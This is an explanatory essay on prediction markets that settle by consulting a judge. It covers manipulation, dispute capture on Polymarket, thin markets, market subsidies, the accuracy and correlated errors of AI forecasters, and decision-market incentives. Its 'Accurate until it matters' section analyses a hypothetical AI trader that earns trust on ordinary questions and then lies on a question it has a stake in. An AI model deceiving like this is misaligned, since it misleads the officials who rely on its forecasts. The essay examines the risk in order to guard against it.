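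The bets opened a gap of ten points between the markets they had raised and those they had lowered.

| Time since the bets | Remaining gap, in percentage points | Share of the effect gone |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

Prices recovered faster in busier markets. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, 37% of the effect disappeared within a week. The figure was 47% when Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, had the same question and 23% when it did not. This difference could be due to chance. Rasooly and Rozzi later repeated the test on 110 Manifold markets that paid in a currency convertible into dollars. Prices seemed to recover faster there, but a gap remained six days later.

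They explain the results with a model in which traders partly believe the price. A trader who would have put the chance at π moves to

λp + (1 − λ)π

after seeing the price p. If λ is zero, she ignores the price and trades against any change she disagrees with. If λ is one, she adopts the price as her own opinion, and a manipulated price never recovers. Small changes may last because they look plausible. Rasooly and Rozzi think their results understate the danger, since a real manipulator could bet repeatedly and vary the amounts.

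This may also explain why the election markets recovered so much faster. Anyone who doubted the price of Bush's re-election could look at polls, the news and other betting sites. Traders who forecast an official's verdict on a spillway have few outside sources to compare the price with, so many of them would probably rely on the price itself. (They may also be few in number, which is a problem even without a manipulator.)

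### Voters who settle their own bets

On Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, people with money at stake can decide what the contracts pay. Polymarket settles disputes through a service called UMA, which treats a proposed result as correct unless somebody posts a bond to challenge it. If the challenges continue, owners of UMA's digital token vote on the answer. As DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* explains, people with more tokens get more votes, and UMA rewards voters who side with the winning answer and penalises those who don't.

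In March 2025, traders on Polymarket had bet $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal proposed by Donald Trump. There was no agreement, but the market paid out as "yes". According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, a large token owner cast many of the "yes" votes after a challenge. Polymarket acknowledged that users had expected a different result but let it stand. That August, Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) described a growing backlash among users.

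Polymarket recorded over 1,150 disputed markets by early June 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to The Defiant (2026). A *Wall Street Journal* investigation from May, which The Defiant summarises, found that the ten largest accounts cast more than half of the votes in most disputes. The *Journal* linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts, and in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the contract. Polymarket replied that disputes affect only 0.2% of its contracts, according to a story carried by Webull. But the disputed contracts are the ones that require judgment to settle, and every contract in a self-consulting market requires it.

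A result can be disputed without capture. In another 2026 market, traders bet on whether Israel and Hezbollah would reach a deal. Israel then made a truce with the Lebanese government, and 87% of the votes were for counting this as such a deal, Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* reports. An honest voter could have read the question either way.

In June, the voters settled a market on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. Polymarket had clarified the rules on 1 June, after the deadline. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power supported "No". Such a large majority is weak evidence that the answer was right, because the system pays voters for agreeing with each other. A voter who privately favoured "Yes" but expected "No" to win had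 a reason to vote "No". Self-resolving markets have the same weakness.

A self-consulting market replaces these voters with one judge. This removes the pressure to agree, but the judge may still have a personal stake. Suppose the official can secretly bet $100 on her own answer. If Yes trades at 34 cents, she makes about $194 by buying Yes and saying yes, but only about $52 by buying No and saying no. In general, she makes more by buying the cheaper side and then ruling for it. If traders expect this, they buy Yes below 50 cents and sell it above. The price ends up at about 50 cents whether or not the plan is safe, as it does for the contract that pays if its own price is below 50 cents.

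The organiser can forbid her to trade, but she might bet through a friend or take a bribe. Somebody who holds 10,000 Yes contracts at 34 cents would gain $6,600 from a guaranteed yes. Capping how many contracts one person may hold would reduce the bribes traders can afford, but not what the contractor can pay from his $1 million.

### Who would correct the price?

The case for welcoming manipulators depends on other traders making money at their expense. In a self-consulting market, those traders make money only if the judge audits the question, because the organiser refunds bets on unaudited questions.

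Suppose the contractor holds the price of Yes at 90 cents by buying 10,000 contracts that an audit would show to be worth 34 cents on average. If an audit follows, he loses $5,600. At Christiano's illustrative audit rate of 0.001%, his expected loss is 5.6 cents, which is also the combined expected profit of everyone who trades against him. That is too little to justify commissioning a $2,000 flood study. McCluskey objected to self-resolving markets for much the same reason.

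The contractor's gain doesn't shrink in the same way. On unaudited questions the price serves as the answer, so he nearly always gets what he paid for. Let V be what he earns if the false price gets the plan approved, L what he loses if there is an audit, and *a* the chance of an audit. If an audit would also cost him the approval, manipulation pays on average whenever

(1 − a)V > aL.

With V at $1 million, an audit rate of 10% deters him only if he stands to lose more than $9 million. At 1% the figure is $99 million, and at 0.001% it is about $100 billion. The organiser could raise the stakes on audited questions, but the honest traders would also need enough money to cover them. AI traders might help, because a system trained to maximise its expected profit may still pursue 5.6 cents, though only if finding the right price costs it less than that.

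Attacking the market through the judge's subquestions is cheaper. In the dam example, the official approves the plan with probability 10% if the price of Yes on the flood question is low when she looks, and 70% if it is high. The contractor buys 10,000 Yes contracts on the main question at 34 cents. If the audit coin picks the main question, he quickly buys Yes on the flood question until its price is high. His main contracts are now worth 70 cents each, a gain of $3,600. The flood question probably won't be audited, in which case the organiser will refund what he spent on it.

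Traders who hold No on the main question have the opposite interest, and they can push the flood price down just as cheaply. The price the official sees may then depend mainly on which side has more money to tie up for an hour. To prevent this, the organiser could give each price she relies on a substantial chance of being audited separately. That would make lying about the flood expensive again, but it would use up much of the time the market was supposed to save her.

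### Persuading the judge

The contractor may not need to move any prices. If he convinces the official that the plan is safe, Yes contracts pay $1 and he gets his approval as well. He can change the outcome by persuasion because traders are betting on the official's answer, not on whether the spillway will fail.

She can't refuse to listen to interested people, because they may know the most about the plan. She also can't rely on the other traders to resist a misleading argument. Their contracts pay according to what she says, so traders who expect the argument to fool her should buy Yes. As with Alice and Bob's odds, the price then reflects their expectation that she will be fooled, and audits confirm it.

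Traders who already hold No contracts have a reason to answer the contractor. Suppose 50 people hold 200 No contracts each, and a $1,000 study would reduce the chance of approval by 40 percentage points. The study would raise the value of their contracts by $4,000 in total but by only $80 per person, so the group would profit from buying it, but no single trader would. One trader could buy many more No contracts before publishing the study, but her purchases would raise the price she pays. The contractor doesn't have this problem, because he would receive the whole $1 million.

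Someone with a stake in the answer may well argue his case unopposed. Carro and colleagues found that judges did better with two opposing advisers than with one, so an organiser could pay somebody to argue the other side on every audited question instead of waiting for a trader to find it profitable to do so.

### Accurate until it matters

A trader that has been right hundreds of times is harder to suspect than the contractor, and its success also gives it more money to move prices with. The reader who raised the problem of harmful traders with Demski expected them to take over the market in this way, then do damage a limited number of times before their losses ended their control.

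In Demski's market, a trader's money grows in proportion to the probability it assigned to the correct answer, and the price is roughly the average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by their money. Suppose a new AI trader starts with 0.1% of the money. On ordinary questions, it assigns the correct answer a probability of 80%, while everyone else assigns it 70%. Each question multiplies the ratio of its money to theirs by 8/7, so after 52 questions it has about half the money in the market.

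The AI trader then faces a question it has a stake in, such as whether a plan is dangerous. The others correctly put the probability of danger at 90%, but the AI trader reports 1%. The market shows about 45%, and an official who would have stopped the plan at 90% may go ahead. If the organiser later scores the question, the AI trader's share of the money falls to about 1%, but it needs only 34 more ordinary questions to regain its earlier share.

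Logical induction limits the damage because its market includes every efficient strategy, including one that copies the dishonest trader's good forecasts and leaves out the lies. Suppose this honest twin starts with a thousandth as much money. Each lie of the kind above reduces the dishonest trader's money by a factor of 90 relative to the twin's, so after two lies the twin has about eight times as much. A real market with a few AI traders may contain no such twin. If nobody else can match the dishonest trader on ordinary questions, it can keep regaining the influence it loses by lying and use it to lie again. The trader loses nothing on a lie if the judge never audits that question.

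Demski agreed that the logical induction algorithm would be "pretty unhelpful" as a design for a real system, but valued the theory as a model of how a reasoner should revise its beliefs. Within that model, researchers can prove a version of the claim that a strong enough reasoner keeps harmful strategies from taking over. Demski also hoped that similar guarantees might hold for people, if they eventually notice and correct any exploitable pattern in their beliefs through deliberation.

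Such guarantees still allow a single harmful lie, so the organiser could cap each trader's influence. If each trader could determine at most 5% of the price, the lie about the dangerous plan would lower the market's estimate only from 90% to about 86%. But the cap would weaken an honest warning just as much. If the best-informed trader correctly put the danger at 90% and everyone else put it at 10%, the market's estimate would be 14%.

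## What happens when few independent traders price a question?

A rule that no trader may determine more than 5% of a price can be met only if there are at least 20 traders. A thin market has too few independent, informed traders, or too little money at stake to attract them, so its price may be little more than one person's guess.

Self-consulting markets are especially likely to be thin because one question leads to many narrower ones, which fewer people care about. The official asks whether the plan allows for a large enough flood, which leads to a question about a rainfall record and then to one about a rain gauge. Hardly anyone is interested in the gauge, even though the whole town cares whether the dam is safe.

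Trading is concentrated in a small share of questions, even on public exchanges, which can choose questions people want to bet on. Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari (2026), in *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets*, analysed 1.14 billion Polymarket trades and found that 1% of events drew 64% of the money. In Le's data, the median Kalshi market had only 47 trades.

### Why would anyone take the other side?

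In 1982, the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved the no-trade theorem. Roughly, if traders start from the same beliefs, reason perfectly, trade only for profit and know all this about each other, private information gives them no reason to trade.

Suppose everyone initially thinks a Yes contract on the flood question is worth 50 cents. A hydrologist then finds an error in the plan's flood figures and offers to sell Yes at 40 cents. An engineer who doesn't know about the error declines, even though the price is below 50 cents, because he realises she would offer it only if she thought the contract was worth less than 40. If she lowers her price to 30 cents, he declines for the same reason. They still wouldn't trade if he had information of his own, because whatever one gains the other loses. Once each has allowed for what the other's offer reveals, they can't both expect to profit.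 Sebastian Marshall raised an informal version of this problem against Christiano's bets between experts.

The theorem doesn't apply to real markets because some people trade for other reasons, such as loyalty or fun. Economists call them noise traders, and their losses pay for the informed traders' research. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) examines Kalshi's markets on the 2024 US elections. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris and had the lowest returns of any group. Those with more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the volume and had the highest returns.

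People have little reason to trade on rain gauge readings for fun, so someone has to pay traders to price the subquestions, most obviously the organiser, who wants the prices.

### A market maker that can afford to lose

The standard way to pay them is Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. A program acts as market maker and sells contracts at prices that depend on how many it has already sold. If it has sold y Yes contracts and n No contracts, its cost function is

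C(y, n) = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

and a trader pays whatever amount her purchase adds to C. The price of one more Yes contract is

e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

which is 50 cents before anyone has traded. The organiser chooses b. A larger b means that each purchase moves the price less, so traders can earn more before their own trades use up the opportunity.

The organiser's loss has a limit. C starts at b ln 2, so by the close the program has collected C(y, n) − b ln 2. If the answer is yes, it owes $1 on each of the y Yes contracts. C(y, n) is always greater than y, because the sum inside the logarithm contains e^(y/b) plus something positive. The loss is therefore always less than

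b ln 2,

and the same holds if the answer is no. With b at $100, the limit is $69.31.

In the dam example, traders brought the price of Yes on the main question from 50 cents down to 34. With b at $100, one trader could do this alone by buying about 66 No contracts for $38.57. If the judge says no, she makes $27.76, and if the judge says yes, she loses the $38.57. If 34% is the right probability, her expected profit is

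0.66 × $27.76 − 0.34 × $38.57 = $5.21.

She needs nobody to trade against, so the no-trade theorem doesn't rule out her trade. But $5.21 pays for only a few minutes of a hydrologist's time. Even if a study settled the question completely, trading on it would earn at most $69 on average in a market that opens at 50 cents. For a $2,000 flood study to be worth its cost, the organiser would have to set b at about $2,900 and be certain to audit the question.

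### The bill for 3,906 questions

Suppose each question leads to five subquestions, and this continues for five levels below the main question. The total is

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,906 questions.

With b at $100, the subsidy could reach about $271,000, but only if the judge audits every question and the traders correctly push every price almost to certainty. If every price ended at 34 or 66 cents and those prices were right, the expected subsidy would be about $20,000, which is all the traders could expect to earn for pricing nearly 4,000 questions.

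The organiser can save a lot by opening subquestions only when an audit calls for them. Suppose the coin picks the main question for an audit and the judge opens five subquestions. Each has a 10% chance of its own audit, which would open five more, and so on. The expected total is about 11 markets. Traders would be paid on only a tenth of the subquestions, but raising b to $1,000 in all 11 markets would make up for that and put less than $8,000 at risk on average.

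The traders would then have no lower-level prices to consult, so they would have to work out for themselves, while the judge waits, what a deeper inquiry would find. It would be even harder to find enough traders for a market settled by later forecasts, because each question would need dozens of people with independent evidence.

### Do busier markets forecast better?

Crane and Strumpf compared Kalshi's prices with forecasts from FiveThirtyEight, a website whose statistical model relied on polls. They used the Brier score, which is 0 for a perfect forecast and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

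| 2024 contests | Money traded on Kalshi | Kalshi's score | FiveThirtyEight's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency, national | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.252 |
| Presidency, 56 states and districts | $48 million | 0.041 | 0.053 |
| 19 Senate races | $10 million | 0.090 | 0.094 |
| 24 House districts | $236,000 | 0.241 | 0.192 |

Kalshi did better than the model in markets with a lot of money and worse in those with little. In the House districts, its prices were barely better than forecasting 50% every time. But those markets were open for only six days, and Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that Kalshi may just have done unusually badly that week. The national score also depends on a single event, in which the markets favoured the candidate who won.

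Capping how much each trader can bet may make prices less accurate too. PredictIt, an exchange that capped each trader at $850 per contract, scored 0.219 on the national race, while the four markets without such a cap scored between 0.166 and 0.185. Crane and Strumpf argue that the cap keeps profit-seeking traders from setting the price. An organiser who capped traders' influence to guard against a dishonest AI might lose accuracy in the same way.

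Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026) studied 679 of Polymarket's largest markets in *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*. They ranked the markets by money, transactions and number of traders, and checked whether the price a week before each market ended was within 25 percentage points of the outcome. The price was that close in 89% of the busiest quarter of markets and 71% of the rest. These results depend on how easy the questions were as well as how good the forecasts were, since even a perfect forecaster would fail this test when the right forecast is 50%.

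The evidence is mixed. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) reports that the number of trades didn't predict accuracy across 1,019 markets, after allowing for other differences between them. Markets where trading was more expensive had smaller errors. The paper attributes this to high costs keeping casual bettors away and leaving specialised questions to people who know the subject.

A few knowledgeable traders may therefore be enough. The Jerusalem Post reports that a working paper by Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues found that about 3% of Polymarket's traders were responsible for most of the movement towards correct prices. But a small market may not attract any of them. If ten traders arrive at random from such a population, there is a 74% chance that none belongs to the 3%. Specialists seek out questions that interest them, but the rain gauge question would compete with every other market for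 their time.

*Crowds Believe in You* (2026) notes that a distortion in market prices can survive if few informed traders oppose it. The paper found that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. Small markets are also cheap to manipulate because few informed traders bet against the manipulator.

### Asking people instead

If hardly anyone will trade on a question, the organiser could instead ask a few people for their probabilities and pay them under a proper scoring rule. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports on an older tournament that compared the two approaches. More than 2,400 people forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. The organisers randomly assigned some to trade in markets and others to state probabilities, alone or in teams.

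Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. But the teams' forecasts beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the combined probabilities for systematic bias. The teams' advantage was greatest early in long-running questions.

Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, asked traders to state their beliefs before each trade. When combined statistically, those beliefs were at least as accurate as the prices from the same people's trades. Forecasts that used both were significantly more accurate than prices alone, so the traders knew things that their trades didn't fully reveal.

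For the dam, this suggests asking three hydrologists about the flood instead of opening a market and hoping they notice it. The main drawback is that the organiser pays each of them, even if they all say the same thing. Under Hanson's rule, by contrast, people who agree with the current price earn nothing, and the organiser loses at most b ln 2, however many take part. The statistical weighting also needs a record of past answers, which would build up slowly because audits are rare.

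### How well can AI models fill the gap?

AI models could look at all 3,906 questions within minutes, including uninteresting ones like the rain gauge question. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026), six language models forecast 3,000 questions from Polymarket. On events after mid-2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better). A forecaster who always gave the overall rate of "yes" answers to such questions would have scored about 0.216, and the smallest model did worse than that.

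This understates what AI traders can do now, because the models saw only the question, without search or documents, and none was released after December 2025. Li and colleagues also didn't compare the models with market prices. The result is still a warning about subquestions for which nobody has given the traders evidence.

Traders also have to learn from each other's trades. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested this with groups of three AI traders in a market run by Hanson's rule. Each trader received private clues, and the group's combined clues determined the right answer. In the two easier versions, the median final price of the right answer was almost $1. In a harder version it was 73 cents, and in the hardest it was 50 cents, the price expected if traders had no information.

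The hardest version resembles a puzzle in which each person can see everyone's face but their own. Each person must work out whether their own face is dirty by reasoning about what the others would have done if it were clean. Most people manage about two steps of such reasoning, and the models seemed to have a similar limit. Longer trading, public messages and advice drawn from earlier markets didn't help significantly.

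In April 2026, Galanis repeated the test with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier versions. In the hardest version they found the answer no more often, but their failures produced prices near 50 cents instead of confident wrong ones. That would help a judge, who could at least see from a price of 50 cents that she should look elsewhere.

A self-consulting market also asks traders to predict what someone else will answer. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), three models predicted whether six others would correctly answer 100 questions in mathematics and logic. They made predictions both with and without betting an imaginary currency at even odds. Their predictions were right 79.1% of the time without betting and 81.5% with it. A gap that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time if betting made no difference.

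Bet size was more informative. The models were right on 168 of the 170 largest bets, but only 74% of the smallest. A judge could use bet size to decide which predictions to rely on.

The predictions required less insight than one might infer from the scores. Two of the six models usually answered wrongly, and the other four nearly always answered correctly. Someone who predicted failure for those two and success for the rest would have been right 86% of the time without reading the questions. The betting models' accuracy rose from 75% to 87% over four rounds of feedback, so they may mostly have learned which models were weak, a shortcut that isn't available when predicting one official's view of a spillway.

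### A thousand copies of one model

More AI traders don't help much if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose N forecasters have errors of the same typical size, and any two of them have errors with correlation ρ. If ρ is 0, the errors are unrelated and tend to cancel when averaged. If ρ is 1, everyone is wrong together. The variance of the average error is

(σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where σ² is the variance of one forecaster's error. Averaging M independent forecasters would give σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasters:

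M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

As N grows, M approaches 1/ρ and goes no higher.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) found a ρ of 0.70 for copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, that traded on questions about common misconceptions. At that value, the formula gives about 1.4 independent forecasters for either ten or 1,000 copies. In tests with up to 40 copies, the market's accuracy stayed between 66% and 70%, while a single copy working alone scored 70%.

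Much of the correlation came from training the models to give answers that graders prefer. Begin and colleagues compared versions of another open model, Tulu 3, from before and after this training. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the large one. The large version's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so less preference training isn't an obvious remedy.

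Two other remedies helped more than adding copies did.

| Ten traders | Error correlation | Effective number | Limit with unlimited traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 0.70 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Copies told to play different roles, such as sceptic or expert | 0.44 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Models from different families | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

Mixing models therefore increased the effective number of independent traders by more than half, but ten traders were still equivalent to only about two independent ones. The models were small, and the questions were chosen because people often get them wrong. Models trained on people's writing may share those errors more than others. Li and colleagues found similar correlations in a different setting. Across their six models, the correlation of squared errors was 0.42 for events up to the end of 2024 and 0.62 for events after mid-2025. Some of this correlation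 is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes everyone's error large, however independently they reasoned.

The organiser might also replace the judge with a copy of the same model to make audits cheaper. Traders would then predict its answers very well, including the mistakes they share with it, so the market would pass the audits despite those mistakes.

### Giving the copies different things to read

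Begin and colleagues' traders had only the question and the current market price, with no private information. Copies of one model should be more useful if one has the rainfall records and another has the concrete tests, provided that the copy with the relevant documents has the most influence. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) offers a way to give that copy the most influence without anyone else seeing the documents.

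Each model gives a probability and a wager, and the combined forecast weights the probabilities by the wagers. Once the answer is known, a model that wagered w receives

w × (its score − a benchmark based on the other models − cw),

where the score comes from a proper scoring rule and the organiser chooses c. The model can't affect the benchmark, so it does best by reporting its true belief, whatever the others do. The last term makes large wagers increasingly expensive. If the model expects to beat the benchmark by A, its best wager is A/(2c), or zero if A is negative.

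Suppose c is 1, and three models predict that they will beat their benchmarks by 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. They wager 0.15, 0.05 and nothing, so their weights in the forecast are 75%, 25% and zero. If the first two put the chance that the flood allowance is large enough at 20% and 60%, the combined forecast is 30%. The organiser can also fix the maximum loss in advance, regardless of how many models join or how much they wager.

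Luo and colleagues tested copies of one model given different documents, groups of different models, and combinations of the two. On medical, scientific and general questions and a set of forecasts, their method was about as accurate as methods that use a central system to learn the weights. This approach is more promising for thin markets than adding copies, because a single well-informed model can dominate the forecast and the others have an incentive not to participate.

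However, the models have to use past payouts to learn when to wager, and rare audits would produce few payouts. The organiser could train the models on questions with known answers, but they would then learn when they tend to be right about the facts rather than when they can predict the judge.

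## What does a price mean if the bet counts only when the judge looks?

Rare audits give traders few payouts to learn from, and how the judge picks questions to audit can also change what the prices mean. In a conditional market, the organiser refunds every bet unless a stated condition holds. A self-consulting market is a conditional market in which the condition is that the judge audits the question. Traders win or lose money only when she does, so they forecast what she will say about the questions she audits. But the organiser uses the prices as answers to all the other questions, and the judge's views on those may be quite different.

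### Which plans reach the judge

Suppose 1,000 dam plans look alike to traders, and the official would approve 400 of them if she studied them all. She has time to study only 100, so her staff send her the ones with the most complete paperwork, which traders can't see. Careful engineers tend to file complete paperwork, so she would approve 60 of these 100.

A Yes contract that counts is then worth 60 cents on average. A trader who sells Yes at 50 cents because she knows the overall rate is 40% loses an average of 10 cents on each contract that counts and gets her money back on the rest. The price therefore tends toward 60 cents. That matches the approval rate for the audited plans, but the official would approve only 340 of the other 900, or 38%.

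In general,

P(yes | audit) = P(yes) × P(audit | yes) / P(audit).

Here the staff audit 15% of the plans she would approve and 10% of all plans, so the price is 0.4 × 0.15/0.10 = 0.6, or 60 cents. If the staff pick plans at random, both audit rates are 10% and the price tends to 40 cents, the correct figure. Showing traders the paperwork would let them price the complete plans correctly, but if the staff never send the judge an incomplete plan, nobody loses money by mispricing the incomplete ones.

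In Christiano's bets between experts, the judge is consulted only when the experts disagree, which also selects unusual cases. Suppose traders price a plan before anyone has examined it closely. The experts will end up agreeing on 80% of such plans, and the judge would approve 90% of those. They will dispute the other 20%, and she would approve 30% of those. She would approve 78% of all the plans, but if she hears only disputes, an early Yes contract is worth 30 cents.

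A trader who thinks 30 cents is too low for a particular plan can try to start a dispute by betting on Yes. But she needs someone to bet against her, and anyone willing to pay for the judge to look at the plan may know of a fault in it.

The organiser can adjust the payments so that auditing disputed plans more often doesn't distort the price. Suppose she audits half of the disputed plans and 1% of the others. With ordinary payments, the early price would be about 34 cents. If she multiplies payments by 2 on disputed plans and by 100 on the others, each plan has the same weight in a trader's expected profit, and the price returns to 78 cents. Survey researchers correct for over-sampled groups in the same way.

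Random audits tie up traders' money in bets that will probably not count. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a newsletter article from the prediction site Manifold, points out that people won't correct a conditional price if a savings account pays more. If a contract trades at 50 cents but should trade at 80, and the chance of an audit is 1%, buying it has an expected return of 0.6%. If the organiser instead promises to audit exactly one question in every 100, traders could use the same money to back bets on all 100, since only one will count.

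Ford ran into a related problem in the mid-2000s, when its employees bet on whether customers would like certain car features if Ford tested them. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* reports that features that traded below their opening price never reached the required level of customer interest, yet traders hadn't priced them close to zero. The essay suggests that traders took a test as a sign that management saw promise in the feature. But Ford later said that it had never shown some of the features to customers and may have cancelled those bets. If so, the recorded failures may include untested features, and the data can't show how optimistic the traders were.

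### Talking down the better repair

A judge may want to compare several actions instead of asking about one. In 1996, Hanson proposed decision markets for this purpose. The organiser opens a conditional market on the result of each action, looks at the prices, takes one action, and refunds the bets on the others.

Suppose the water authority can repair the old spillway (A) or dig a new one (B), and each contract pays $1 if the chosen spillway passes an inspection two years later. The authority will choose the option with the higher price. A trades at 30 cents and B at 65. One trader knows that the true chances of passing are 60% for A and 70% for B.

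If the organiser pays each trader the amount by which they improve the forecast's Brier score, a trader who moves a price from p to the true probability q expects to earn (q − p)².

| What she reports | Repair chosen | Her expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
| A 60%, B 70% (honest) | B | (0.70 − 0.65)² = 0.0025 |
| A 60%, B 50% | A | (0.60 − 0.30)² = 0.09 |

She earns 36 times as much by making B look worse than it is, and the authority chooses the worse repair. The lie costs her nothing because the organiser refunds bets on B.

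Other traders provide some protection. If somebody who knows the truth about B raises its price back to 70 cents, the authority chooses B and the false report costs the trader who made it 0.0375. She still does better by lying unless the chance of such a correction is above about 69%, and in a thin market the chance could easily be lower.

The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm formalised this problem in 2010 and proved that no scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy for every trader when the organiser always takes the action that looks best. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, extends the result to any decision rule that can give some action zero probability. If two traders disagree only about an action that the organiser won't take, any given report would earn both the same amount, so no payment rule can make each do strictly best by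 reporting their own opinion.

### Giving every action a chance

Chen and colleagues also give a remedy. The organiser takes each action with at least some small probability, and divides the payments by the probability of the action she took. If that probability is d and the ordinary payment is s, a trader expects

d × (s/d) = s.

The probability cancels out, so traders have no reason to influence the choice. The trader in the example would expect 0.09 for correcting A and 0.0025 for correcting B, whichever repair the authority was likely to choose.

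Suppose the authority gives A a 1% chance, so it multiplies payments on A by 100. The trader has moved A from 30% to 60%. If the authority carries out A and the spillway passes, Brier's rule gives her 0.33 × 100 = 33 units. If the spillway fails, she owes 27. At $1,000 a unit, she needs to be able to pay $27,000 on a bet that will probably never count. The organiser's maximum loss also grows. Under Hanson's logarithmic rule with b at $100, it rises from $69 to about $6,900, and it has no limit as the chance of carrying out A approaches zero.

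An organiser can use her budget to work out the lowest probability she can give each action. If she can risk $1,000 and the ordinary maximum loss is $69, that minimum is 6.9%. She can give the remaining probability to the action that looks best.

The authority then has to build the worse spillway about one time in 14. Chen and colleagues doubt that anyone would believe such a promise, since a manager who has just learned which of two developers is faster won't want to hire the slower one. If traders expect the organiser to ignore the dice, they will again bet only on the action that looks best.

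A self-consulting market avoids this difficulty because an audit doesn't require anyone to build anything. The official can study both repairs and give her opinion of each, which settles both sets of bets. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), a paper on paying for advice, lists such substitutes for the real outcome among its fixes for decision markets. But the substitute here is her opinion, so traders will favour the repair she would prefer even if they know the other is safer.

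### Asking for a recommendation

The organiser may not need forecasts for every action. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends one action and forecasts its outcome. The organiser follows the recommendation and pays the expert according to the forecast and the result. They ask which payment rules make it best for the expert to give an honest recommendation and an honest forecast.

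Under Brier's rule, an honest forecaster who thinks a repair has probability q of success expects a penalty of q(1 − q). That is 0.21 for a repair with a 70% chance of success and zero for one that is certain to fail. An expert choosing between these repairs would therefore do best by recommending the hopeless one and correctly predicting its failure.

A small change fixes this. Let r be the forecast probability of success, and let y be 1 if the repair succeeds and 0 if it fails. Pay the expert

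2ry − r².

If the true probability is q, her expected payment is q² − (r − q)². She does best by reporting r = q, which earns her q² on average. That is 0.49 for the new spillway, 0.36 for the old one and nothing for a hopeless repair, so she also does best by recommending the new spillway. The payment works as if she had bought 2r contracts on the project's success for a total of r², so she wants the project to succeed.

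This doesn't hold in an ordinary market, where each trader is paid only for improving on the previous forecast. Moving the forecast from p to q earns (q − p)² on average, as under Brier's rule, and the trader is again better off talking B down.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids this problem by paying forecasters for outperforming each other. With two forecasters, each is paid their own score minus the other's, so the payments always add up to zero. The organiser judges each action by its most favourable forecast and takes the action that ranks highest. The paper proves that this selects the best action in any equilibrium.

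Suppose two forecasters know the true figures for repairs A and B, and both report 60% for A and 50% for B. The organiser chooses A and they tie. If one of them raises her forecast for B to 70%, the organiser chooses B, and the honest forecaster expects to win by (0.5 − 0.7)² = 0.04. So a forecaster who overrates a repair to get it chosen expects to lose, as long as at least one honest rival knows enough about that repair to expose the false forecast. The scheme also assumes that neither forecaster cares which repair is chosen.

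### Effect or correlation?

Hanson's most ambitious use for decision markets is a form of government he calls futarchy. Voters choose a measure of how well the country is doing, traders bet on how each policy would affect it, and the government adopts the policies with the better prices. A company's board could also use such markets for advice, with the company's share price as the measure.

The blogger Dynomight objected in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (June 2025) that conditional prices show what correlates with a decision, which can differ from what the decision causes. If Tesla's board fired Elon Musk, traders might infer that its chair had turned against him and would hurt the company in other ways. The share price could then be lower in the market conditional on firing him, even if firing him would help.

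The official could make the same mistake. Suppose 60% of plans like hers are sound and the rest would fail. If she studies each plan, she approves all the sound ones and rejects nine in ten of the faulty ones. Out of 100 plans, she approves 60 sound ones and 4 faulty ones, so a contract on "the spillway survives, if she approves the plan" is worth 94 cents. If she takes that price as a reason to approve a plan without studying it, the spillway has only a 60% chance of surviving.

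Others had noticed the problem earlier. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a post from 2015, gives an example in which whether Kim Jong-Un still leads North Korea affects both Hillary Clinton's chance of being elected and the risk of a nuclear attack. Market prices would then show a correlation between her election and an attack, even though electing her wouldn't cause one. Srinivasan and colleagues mention a health programme that governments adopt only when many people are dying. Expected deaths may be higher when the programme is adopted than when it isn't, even if it works.

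In July 2026, Marginal Revolution's *From prediction markets to decision markets and beyond* gave election prices a causal reading, estimating that the Senate candidate Graham Platner was reducing the Democrats' chance of winning by about 10 percentage points compared with an unknown replacement. The post warns that this assumes the news changed the odds of his dropping out without separately affecting the party's prospects. Contracts on the party's chances with and without him would give a more direct estimate, but a scandal bad enough to force him out might also hurt whoever replaced him.

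### Two coins on Manifold

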